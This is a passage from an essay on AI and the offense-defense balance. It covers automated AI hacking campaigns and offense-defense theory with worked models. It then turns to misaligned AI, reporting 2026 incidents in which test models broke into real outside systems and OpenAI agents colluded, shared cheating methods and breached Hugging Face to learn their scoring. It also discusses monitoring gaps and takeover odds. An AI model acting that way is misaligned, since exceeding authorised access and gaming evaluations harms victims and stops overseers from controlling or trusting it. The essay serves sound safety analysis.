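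The attacker gained full control of only 12 organizations' networks. That low number does not prove that the other organizations' defenses worked, because the attacker had not yet tried to go further at many of them. GreyNoise takes the campaign as evidence that ordinary precautions still help, and a commercial firewall did stop at least one attack. The attacker did not fully control the agents, which broke into servers in several of the 28 countries that the attacker had tried to exclude.

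The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public could not have prevented the campaign, because a weaker model could exploit a flaw that PaperCut had just announced.

In November Google reported an operation that needed even less human involvement. As Otto describes it, a group of AI agents watched for patches to widely used software, identified the flaw each patch fixed, and attacked systems that had not installed it. Google believes this was the first attack to run from start to finish without a person. The operator was probably a Russian speaker, and the victims seem to have included French media, entertainment and education websites. These flaws already had patches, and as of September Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system to exploit zero-days against real targets, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

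Skilled attackers have long studied patches to find the flaws being fixed. AI makes this fast and cheap enough to do for every patch, so releasing a fix now puts people who are slow to install it in more danger than it used to. Developers can't avoid the problem by holding fixes back, since attackers may already know about the flaw, as they did with PaperCut.

Attackers do not need a government's resources to run an automated campaign. RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes another one, run by a single opportunistic individual in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. Attackers have also used defenders' tools. Markovic reports an FBI warning that they had been targeting banks, hospitals and government bodies since at least August with a free program designed for testing an organization's own security.

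So far the automated attacks are easy to notice. Google says the tools "trade stealth for velocity," leaving traces that help defenders detect them. Many AI-written exploits also fail. When the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work. Defenders can still waste time working out which ones are real.

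### Whether defenders will catch up

One optimistic argument is that attackers should eventually have little left to find if defenders keep searching, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and each repair removes one for good. Developers can also use the same models to check new code before they release it. In April 2026, Francis deSouza, an executive at Google Cloud, predicted that code would become harder to exploit than ever once developers built AI into their everyday work, but he also warned about the period before then (deSouza, 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*).

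The best evidence for this comes from curl. Its maintainers had checked it with several AI tools before Glasswing. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. We would expect this result if the earlier tools had already found nearly everything.

But the supply of flaws may not be so limited in practice. Curl rejected 19 of the 34 later reports from OSS Scanner, so up to 15 may have been real vulnerabilities in a program that had seemed almost clean. A better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, and programmers keep adding new code. If different searchers were increasingly finding the same flaws, that would suggest the supply was running out. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,654, but so suddenly that the rise probably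 reflects a change in record-keeping.

The pessimistic argument is that repairing more flaws doesn't help if attackers can exploit each one before users install the fix. The PaperCut campaign shows this can happen, and the rise in zero-days means more attacks are beginning before a fix exists. Epoch AI expected that if models like Mythos became widely available, organizations would have to install patches much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

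The two arguments are compatible, because the first is mostly about the long run and the second is about the present. DeSouza accepted both, calling the transition a "critical window of risk." For now there is more evidence for the pessimistic view, since the attacks have already happened and the cleaner software is mostly a prediction. The transition could last a long time for what Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge organizations, which are slow to adopt new defenses. Many of them run old software that nobody is checking with the best models.

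Lohn's question of which way a new technology shifts the balance therefore has different answers for different defenders. Microsoft can find a flaw, repair it and send the fix to its customers. A company that depends on outside developers, like the one in Lohn's example, can't fix their software by buying a better model. A school that runs its own PaperCut server has to wait for the patch and then install it before an attacker's agents reach the server. PaperCut also sells a cloud version, and customers who use cloud software can leave updates to the vendor.

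Staged release gives developers more time to find, confirm and repair flaws in private. It does much less for the people who have to install the repairs, because they can't begin until the developer publishes the patch, and by then attackers can study it too.

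## Theories of what happens when both sides gain the same tool

In 2026 language models helped Microsoft repair its software while attackers used similar models to break into schools. Scholars have tried since the 1970s to predict which side gains when both have the same technology, but they have never agreed on how to measure the offense-defense balance. In a simple model from 2019, if attackers and defenders improve at the same rate, the attackers may gain at first and the defenders later.

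### Jervis and the security dilemma

Robert Jervis gave offense-defense theory its modern form in a 1978 article about the security dilemma, which arises when the steps one country takes to protect itself make another country less safe. Jervis asked, in effect, how much a country must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on offense, and whether a country does better to strike first with the forces it has or to wait.

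The cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends, affects whether an arms race dies out. If offsetting a dollar takes 50 cents and one country adds $100 million to its forces, its rival adds $50 million, the first country responds with $25 million, and the race dies out after about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar takes two dollars, the responses are $200 million, $400 million and $800 million, and the race continues until one side gives up or runs out of money.

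The advantage of striking first matters more in a crisis, because even a country that wants peace may attack if it expects to lose by waiting. Many European leaders before 1914 believed that striking first gave this advantage, because Prussia had won its wars under Bismarck quickly. Defenders instead had the advantage in the trench warfare that followed.

Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder when defensive weapons looked different from offensive ones, because a country could then protect itself without alarming its neighbors. This is often impossible when attackers and defenders use the same technology. If a government agency collects software flaws, for example, outsiders can't tell whether it means to repair them or exploit them.

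The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 fits Jervis's account fairly well, since it limited missile defenses, which cost more to build than the warheads needed to overcome them. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads after signing it, so the security dilemma was evidently not their only reason for building them.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) reports that by 2000 researchers had used the theory to explain arms races, alliances, the outbreak of the First World War and the conflicts in the former Yugoslavia. Critics replied that the theory could explain almost anything because its main variable had no agreed definition and could not be measured.

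Glaser and Kaufmann wrote their 1998 article to answer these two criticisms. They argued that the critics had exaggerated how hard it is to measure the ratio of costs. To measure it, they assume that each side chooses its best available strategy, and they treat differences in skill as a separate factor.

The argument continued that winter in *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory*, an exchange of letters between Glaser, Goddard and colleagues (1998). As Lynn-Jones summarizes it, the critics said Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio still confused the offense-defense balance with power and skill, and ignored how each side's choices in a war affect the other's.

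The radar war shows why skill is hard to separate from technology. The Germans recovered from Window within about two months, mostly by changing their tactics. An analyst using Glaser and Kaufmann's method would assume that the Germans used the better tactics from the start. Window would then have shifted the balance only a little, and the low British losses at Hamburg would mostly reflect German unreadiness. That description is reasonable in hindsight, but the method would not have helped anyone in July 1943 predict the losses in August, because nobody yet knew which tactics would work best.

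Van Evera defined the balance more broadly, to include military doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy as well as technology, but this raised a different problem. Critics said it made the theory's main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, close to true by definition. Other researchers tested whether the balance explained who won battles and how often wars broke out, and concluded that it did not. At a Harvard conference in 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter said it was time to give up on the theory. Lynn-Jones thought it was worth keeping, but advised scholars to stop looking for a single balance and accept that there were several, between pairs of countries, within regions and across the world.

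A 2026 essay by The Course Correct makes a similar point about AI and biotechnology. It argues that an offense-defense balance exists only for a particular attacker, defender and objective, so a technology that improves one balance may worsen another. The essay criticizes what it calls "naive defensive acceleration," the belief that speeding up defensive technologies is the main thing people need to do to be safe. Buterin is the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration in general.

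The essay uses invented countries to show how this could happen. Suppose country A needs $3 to overcome each $1 of B's defenses, while B needs only $1 to overcome each $6 of A's. A would do even worse by defending than by attacking, because it must spend $6 to offset each $1 that B spends on attack. Each $1 that B spends offsets $3 of A's spending if B defends and $6 if B attacks. Both countries therefore get more for their money by attacking. Multiplying the two ratios gives a compound balance, an idea borrowed from Glaser and Kaufmann. In this example the balance is 3 × 1/6, or 1/2, and any result below 1 favors attack.

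If A builds walls that raise the second ratio from 1/6 to 1, the compound balance rises to 3 and both countries do better to defend. But suppose another neighbor of A has a biological weapon it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls would protect that country from the disease too, so A would be safer from B but less safe from its other neighbor. American missile defense is a milder real example, because interceptors meant for North Korean missiles also gave China a reason to build more silos.

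This criticism is strongest when either side might strike first. It matters less for a school protecting its print server, since the school would not attack anyone. The essay accepts that some conflicts, such as those with lone terrorists, have a fixed attacker and defender. It still supports better defenses, but argues for putting more effort into alliances and into institutions that investigate threats.

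### When both sides invest more

A ratio such as 3 to 1 also leaves out how much the two sides spend in total. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed in 2019 why $6 million of attack may not overcome $2 million of defense, even if $3 million just overcomes $1 million.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use economists' contest success function, F(*A*, *D*), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. Increasing *A* and *D* while keeping them equal shows how the balance between attack and defense changes with scale. Doubling the defender's budget can do much more than double the protection, because a wall along half a border is nearly useless if the attacker can walk around it, while a wall along the whole border may be very hard to pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because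 cost was one reason the French did not extend the Maginot Line, their chain of border forts, along the Belgian frontier.

In one model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of ten points on a front. Only a limited number of troops, which we can call one unit, can usefully fight at one point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. Each defender can stop two attackers.

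If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit. The defenders there stop 0.2, and 0.8 gets through. If each side has two units, the attacker sends one unit to each of two points, and 0.6 gets through at each, for a total of 1.2. This growth helps the attacker, but with four units each, the total falls to 0.8, and with five units each, nothing gets through. The defender now has half a unit at every point, and the attacker can't fit enough troops into any one point to overcome it.

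The Western Front fits this model, because by the end of 1914 the armies were large enough to leave no gap in the line. Machine guns and barbed wire also helped the defenders by letting each man in a trench stop more attackers.

Defenders gain in the end only if they can cover every point of attack, and if a fully covered point is safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense can cover every point. In the earlier example of 100 warheads and 400 interceptors, with independent shots, an average of 3.4 warheads got through. If both sides double their numbers, 6.8 get through, and the number keeps rising as both sides build more. The defender could stop this only by filling the sky with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Drones might suit defenders better, because they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

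### A worked example with ten flaws

The same pattern appears in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a chance *x* of finding each flaw. The searches are independent, and the defender repairs everything it finds. For a given flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it is *x*(1 − *x*). The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is 1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))¹⁰.

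| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws only the attacker has | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

When both sides are bad at searching, the attacker finds few flaws, but the defender has probably missed those few. Better tools help the attacker until both sides find half the flaws. After that, they help the defender, because it has repaired so many flaws that the attacker has trouble finding any that remain. If both sides start out finding 10% of the flaws, the defender becomes safer than it was at the start only when both find more than 90%.

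Garfinkel and Dafoe use almost the same model, but they calculate the average number of flaws that only the attacker has, as in the middle column. That average suits a spy agency that wants to collect many flaws. The chance of having at least one matters more to a thief who needs a single way in, and that chance is harder to reduce. If a program has 1,000 flaws and the defender finds 99% of them, the attacker would still have about ten to itself on average, and would almost certainly have at least one.

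The example also shows the value of a head start. If the defender finds 90% of the ten flaws while the attacker finds only 50%, the attacker's chance of having one falls from 94% to 40%.

All of this assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Suppose both sides find 99% of the original ten, but an update introduces two more, and each side has a 50% chance of having found each new one. The attacker's chance of having a usable flaw rises from 9% to 49%. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defenders to win in the long run only if they can find the large majority of their flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

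Slow patching does even more damage to the result. Suppose again that both sides find 99% of the flaws, but a computer has a one-in-five chance of missing each available repair. The attacker then has about a 90% chance of finding a way in. Even if both sides found every flaw, the chance would still be 89%, so better searching can't solve the problem. In practice, missing repairs tend to cluster, because some organizations install nearly everything and others install almost nothing. The organizations that keep up would be much safer than in this example, and the rest would be even more exposed.

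The two searches may not be independent either. If one of the ten flaws is in an old component that no defender checks, an attacker who searches there will probably get in, even if the defender has covered the other nine well. Attackers have strong reason to look in such places. But if both sides run the same tool on the same code, they will tend to find the same flaws, which the defender can then repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may produce more of this overlap than human searchers do, which would favor the defender. Defenders therefore have a good reason to use the same tools as attackers, even if they also have better ones.

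In the AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws. That result shows how much the overlap between the flaws each side finds could matter. If an attacker and a defender each found flaws at that rate independently, the attacker would find nearly eight that the defender had missed. If both ran the same seven systems and got the same results, the attacker would find none that the defender had missed.

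### Does the balance rarely change?

Some people in the debate about AI are skeptical of such models because they think history shows that the balance between attack and defense rarely changes, even when technology does. Their main evidence is the rate of deaths in war, which varied widely from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend. The rate was about as high in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.

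They also point to computers and biology. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor made the internet unusable. American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which one would not expect if attackers had suddenly gained a huge advantage. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

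One proposed explanation is that most attackers also have something to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also threatens its users. Britain, for example, long delayed using Window against German radar because German bombers could then use it against British radar. The delay ended once the German bomber force was weak, so such restraint may last only while the other side can retaliate.

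The figures for war deaths are poor evidence about the balance between offense and defense, because deaths also depend on how long countries are willing to fight. The First World War was extremely deadly partly because defense was strong and neither side could win quickly. The usual graph of these deaths also has a logarithmic scale, which makes swings from about 1 to 100 deaths per 100,000 people look modest.

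The cyber figures have a selection problem. People put their money and secrets online only when they think they can protect them, so the share of online business that attackers damage may stay small whether the balance favors attack or defense. Encryption, for example, clearly shifted the balance far toward the defender, and if ciphers had remained as breakable as Enigma, there would be far fewer online banks. Losses can also stay steady because defenders adjust their spending to keep losses tolerable, as card issuers do.

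Biological attacks may begin only once their cost falls below a threshold. If an attack costs a hundred times more than any terrorist can afford, a tenfold fall in price will not produce any attacks, but a second tenfold fall might. Reading a genome is also only one of the steps an attacker would need to take, and the price of doing so has been low for only a short time.

The six centuries of records have another selection problem, because nobody could study them if an earlier technology had destroyed civilization. Their survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A long-run average is also a poor guide to the danger any one society faces. Many peoples have lost their land or independence to an invader with a temporary advantage, and a later return to balance did not restore either.

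It is less certain that the worst wars are becoming deadlier. The record contains no wars before 1600 that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 in a year, and several since. But a few enormous wars account for so many of the deaths that chance alone could produce an apparent trend. The figures are compatible with either a rising or a constant risk of catastrophe.

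## What carries over to misaligned AI and what does not

Nearly all the attackers in the earlier cases were people using a tool. A misaligned AI would itself be the attacker, and the defenders might depend on copies of it or on systems trained in much the same way. Optimists point out that the defenders will have advanced AI too, and probably much more of it. Pessimists reply that attack is easier than defense in some fields, and that the defenders may not get a second chance.

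### The defenders' advantages

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version of the optimistic argument in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He said that if an AI behaved badly, by accident or by design, smarter and better-behaved AIs would take it down, "the same way we have police or armies." He favored releasing AI models openly, so that progress would be fast and people with bad intentions would always be behind.

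In a 2019 online exchange with other researchers, reproduced in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun claimed that a machine designed only to neutralize a dangerous superintelligent one would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. That reason looks weak now, because systems that used general language models in the AI Cyber Challenge found 22 flaws that a specialized fuzzer had missed.

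A misaligned AI would probably begin with a small share of the world's computing power. Companies and governments would hold the rest and could use it to run many systems of similar ability. They would also own the data centers, power supplies and networks, and could lawfully disconnect a machine or freeze a bank account. The AI would have to steal or secretly rent whatever it needed. LeCun has argued that even a very intelligent machine depends on physical equipment, which people can attack without being especially clever.

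The largest developers may also stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues note that these companies have increased their spending on computing faster than everyone else and can keep their best algorithms private, so their lead can grow even as AI gets cheaper. They would usually discover a dangerous capability first and have some time to prepare for it.

Vitalik Buterin objected to *AI 2027* because people often imagine a future attacker against present-day defenses. He wants to speed up technologies that mainly protect people, such as air filters against airborne disease. Clem Delangue, chief executive of the AI model and data host Hugging Face, took a similar view after AI agents broke into the company's systems in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere."

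The protection defenders get from having more resources depends on the offense-defense balance. Suppose they control 95% of the relevant computing power and a misaligned AI controls 5%, a ratio of 19 to 1. The AI can win only if attacking takes less than a nineteenth of the resources that defending does. That would be a remarkable advantage in most kinds of conflict, but not all. By one estimate, the United States would have to spend about $300 on space interceptors to offset each extra dollar North Korea spent on missiles.

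### Fields that favor attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that biology and critical infrastructure both strongly favor the attacker. Developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a pathogen, and the pathogen replicates in the meantime. Power grids and water systems often run software that has gone unpatched for years or even decades. Some can't stop for an update, some need old software to work with other equipment, and some use programs whose developer has gone out of business. Physical damage can also last, because a large transformer may take years to replace.

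They do not think attackers have the advantage everywhere, and mention Google's Chrome browser as software that frequent updates have made more resilient. But an AI that wanted to defeat humanity could choose how to attack, and securing browsers would not help defenders against a disease.

In 2024 LeCun answered the worry about biology by citing a RAND Corporation study that found the models of the time did not make it easier to plan a biological attack. He accepted that future systems might be different. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that some leading models without safeguards already did better than experts on many virology tests.

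Good air filters would reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including new ones, much as charcoal in a gas mask stopped a wide range of gases. Defenders therefore don't need a cure for every pathogen. But people would have to install the filters in most buildings before an attack. Although Britain could give every soldier in France a mask within weeks of the first chlorine attack, nobody could refit a country's buildings that quickly.

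The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the pessimistic argument in a 2019 article, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis." He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His example was a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials. Before they did the research, physicists could not have known that nuclear weapons would need rare materials and a large industry.

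According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if people keep inventing things, they will eventually reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they become much better at preventing dangerous acts and at cooperating across borders. Bostrom did not claim to know that the hypothesis is true. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The comparison is useful mainly as a warning about the historical record, because a long run of draws without a black ball shows only that black balls are not very common.

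AI would let people, and perhaps misaligned systems, discover both dangerous and protective technologies much faster, so the outcome could depend on which came first. If defenders have most of the computing power, an optimist can reasonably hope that they will usually find the protection first. But a catastrophic technology that anyone can use could do its damage even if defenders discover it themselves, because the knowledge may leak before they have built a defense.

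### When the defender's own AI is misaligned

Unlike a gas mask, an AI used for defense might pursue a goal of its own. This was one of the main disagreements in the 2019 exchange. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who had written an article on the subject with LeCun, suggested building robots whose only purpose was to stop other robots from killing people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who studies AI risk, called the idea terrifying. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, took Russell to mean that the protectors could be misaligned too, and would already have weapons.

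LeCun replied that the protectors would be more like police, with authority only over other AIs. He also thought that if people could build an AI too clever for them to give safe goals, they could build an equally powerful AI to set those goals. Bengio pointed out that when researchers use one AI model to judge another during training, the judge tends to be biased. If the judge stays fixed, the other model can learn to satisfy it without doing what the researchers wanted.

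In 2026, several companies learned that their models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Developers run these tests to find out what a model can do and what safeguards it needs, so the tests are part of the defense. In a typical test, the model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

Anthropic found four such incidents involving its Claude models. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside testing company had mistakenly left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the test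 with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the fictional target had the same name. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped once it recognized that they were real. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) describes a similar break-in by a Meta model.

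One testing company, Irregular, ran the tests for Anthropic, Google and Meta, and told reporters that the same fault caused the incidents. This was a correlated failure in an ordinary human organization, since one contractor's mistake exposed three developers at once. The fault does not explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorized actions.

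The most worrying incident involved several OpenAI models, mainly one that the company used only for internal research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running many copies of the models as agents on separate hacking tasks, and meant each to work alone. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, began sharing ways to cheat, and eventually broke into Hugging Face to look for information about how OpenAI would score the test.

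*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack took off, more than 90% joined quickly. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and wrong, but took part because they thought it would help the group. One agent paused to consider whether it had permission, then went ahead after another posted "GO."

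These agents were misaligned because they did things their developers did not intend or accept. The incident is also good evidence that copies of one model are poor checks on one another. They may all miss the same dangerous action, just as interceptors of the same design could all miss the same warhead.

Defenders can reduce this problem by using models from different developers. The 2026 incidents give this some support, since Gemini stopped at a point where Mythos 5 often continued. Behavior also varied among copies of one model, as some OpenAI agents refused to join the attack and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. But developers use similar methods and training data, so models from different companies may still share some weaknesses.

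The victim's experience is more encouraging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own AI tools helped detect the intrusion. AI agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken people days. The company published its account on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. The defending AI was a different model from the attacker's and caused no reported trouble.

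Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The OpenAI agents were running with fewer safeguards than the company's public products have, so in this case safeguards meant to keep AI from helping attackers slowed only the defender.

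None of these incidents shows an AI trying to take power. The developers had told the models to hack something and had removed some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make such attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less common. Anthropic found no sign that its models had worked together, hidden what they did or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. It also searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

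We also can't estimate from these incidents how often a model would betray the people it was defending, because none of the models involved was guarding anything. Newer models may be safer. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done in a real system.

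### One success in 1,000 tries

Suppose an attack succeeds once in every 1,000 tries. For a card issuer, this would be an excellent result. The average British card fraud costs £158, so 1,000 attempts would cost the issuer about £158, or 16 pence each. It could refund the customer, replace the card and count the loss toward its managed loss rate.

Now suppose that the defenders cannot recover from even one successful attack. If each try has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that the defense survives 1,000 independent tries is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of disaster. To bring that down to 1%, the defenders would have to cut the attacker's chance on each try to about one in 100,000.

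Hendrycks and colleagues describe a stricter standard. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. At that rate, 1,000 tries would carry a 0.3% chance of disaster.

The 63% figure assumes that the defenders learn nothing from failed attacks. If they instead learn enough to halve the attacker's chance of success after every 100 tries, the total chance of disaster never rises above about 18%, however long the attacks continue. If they could find and shut down the attacker after its first failure, the risk would be one in 1,000.

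Most failed attacks teach the defender something, which is one reason the earlier cases are encouraging. German air defenses recovered from Window because the Germans still had fighters and crews after Hamburg. Hugging Face also recovered from the attack on it by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen passwords.

Defenders might not get many failed attempts by a misaligned AI to learn from. If the AI expected people to shut it down after a failed attempt, it would have a reason to behave well until it thought it could win. Defenders would then face a few attempts that were each likely to succeed. If they can learn from failures, this is worse than facing 1,000 attempts that are each unlikely to succeed.

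A complete takeover would probably need several successes in a row. An AI might have to escape from its developer's computers, obtain money and equipment, stay hidden, and then do enough damage to stop people from responding. If it had an even chance at each of five such steps, and any failure ended the attempt, it would succeed about 3% of the time. The odds are this low only if defenders notice a failed step and can act on it, because an AI that could retry each step until it worked would get through all five.

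Hendrycks and colleagues describe a shorter path, in which an AI takes control of robots and uses them to spread biological weapons. The AI would still have to make the weapons and find enough capable robots to release them, which gives defenders some chance to interrupt it. They would have to do so before the release, because they could not undo it.

### Speed

The defenders in the earlier cases usually had weeks or months to respond, but an AI attack can develop much faster. On the evening of 8 July, an OpenAI agent posted the first message on the board that the agents later used to plan the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours, and three days later they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. On 19 July, OpenAI's security staff received the alarm that led them to the agents.

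People were the slowest part of OpenAI's response. In late May, during an earlier experiment, a team at the company had seen an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also used software to monitor its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. The company says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

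AI progress could also speed up. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if AI development as a whole became only ten times faster, developers would make a decade's progress in a year. In eleven weeks, about as long as Britain took to equip its army against chlorine, AI would then advance as much as it would in two years at the old rate. Institutions that take years to pass a law or replace a cipher would fall much further behind.

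Defenders can also use AI to work faster, as Hugging Face did. Some steps in an attack, such as growing a pathogen or building a factory, take time however fast the attacker thinks. LeCun's argument relies on progress being gradual. He told TIME that powerful AI would come from a long series of improvements, with safeguards added along the way, and that nobody would switch on a giant computer that took over the world a minute later.

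Some of the steps that slow defenders down are hard to automate. After the attack, OpenAI told its staff to pause an experiment if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm was false, and it plans to let software shut down the most serious cases. This makes sense for a research experiment, because pausing one does little harm. An automatic system that disconnected hospitals or power stations would need to raise far fewer false alarms, and real attacks would be so rare that most of its alarms might still be false.

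### Whether threats would work

Some of the restraint in the earlier cases came from fear of retaliation. Britain held back Window partly because Germany might copy it, and nuclear powers rely on deterrence because they can't stop a large attack. A misaligned AI has no cities or citizens to lose, so it would not have the same reason for restraint.

A misaligned AI could have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a fear of death. Russell's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if somebody switches it off. LeCun answered that the reason disappears once the coffee arrives, and that sensible designers would add safeguards to the goal. If Russell is right, however, people could threaten a misaligned AI with shutdown. Zador made roughly this point when he said that killing humans would be risky for a robot because humans might retaliate.

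The threat works only if the AI does better by behaving well. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 points, continuing to run under human control at 10, and being shut down at 0. It will attack if its chance of success is above 10%. If people raise the value of running under human control to 40, it will attack only if its chance is above 40%. But if it expects them to replace it next month anyway, it has nothing to lose and will attack even with a 1% chance of success.

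An AI may not calculate this way, and one that runs as many copies may care little about losing any one of them. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents persuaded others that were near the end of their allotted work to run experiments that would help the group, even though the agents running them would probably ruin their own tasks. Threatening to shut down one of those agents would have achieved little.

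Defenders would also have to know which system had attacked them. When Hugging Face published its report, it did not know which model was responsible or who was running it. Defenders could more easily deter the people who build or release dangerous AI than the AI itself. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rival governments threaten to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one country dominance or to escape control. Such threats might prevent a misaligned AI from existing, but they would not help against one that had already escaped.

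Losing deterrence matters less for defenses that never depended on it. A gas mask protected a soldier whether or not the enemy feared retaliation, and a patched software flaw is as useless to an AI as to a human criminal. The defenders most at risk now rely on an enemy's caution because they have no adequate protection, as every country does against nuclear weapons and most do against engineered diseases.

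### A lead of months or a lead in kind

Most of the optimistic argument depends on the defenders' AI being nearly as good as the attacker's. A gap of a few months may be tolerable if the defenders have far more computing power. But an AI that had improved itself very quickly might be able to do things that no number of weaker systems could do or understand. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such a system could be as hard to contain as an adult would be for a group of three-year-olds.

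Pilz and colleagues give one reason to take this seriously. A model's measured performance usually improves smoothly, but new abilities can appear suddenly. Doubling the computing power might make one model slightly better at programming and give another an ability that no earlier model had.

They also give a reason for doubt, which is that performance on many tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a much better program would make little difference. Some security tasks may be similar. A more intelligent attacker can't find flaws in a program if the defenders have fixed them all, and no amount of intelligence makes it practical to try every 256-bit key.

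The attacker can avoid such a limit by using a different method. Codebreakers found mathematical shortcuts around long keys, and German chemists turned to mustard gas, which attacked the skin as well as the lungs.

Which system is misaligned also matters. The largest developers are likely to reach new capabilities first, which helps defenders as long as they can trust the newest models. But if the misaligned system is a developer's newest internal model, everyone else has only older models to use against it. An internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

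In that case the gap was evidently not decisive, because Hugging Face could investigate the attack with an open-weight model. But by then the agents had spent a weekend moving through its systems, and they were only looking for a way to pass a test. An AI with a more ambitious goal and a larger lead might have done more harm in that time.

Defenders' best protection against an unfamiliar attack may be measures that work even if no one understands the attack, such as unalterable backups, air filters, and machines disconnected from any network. These can limit the damage from many kinds of attack, but each covers only certain routes.
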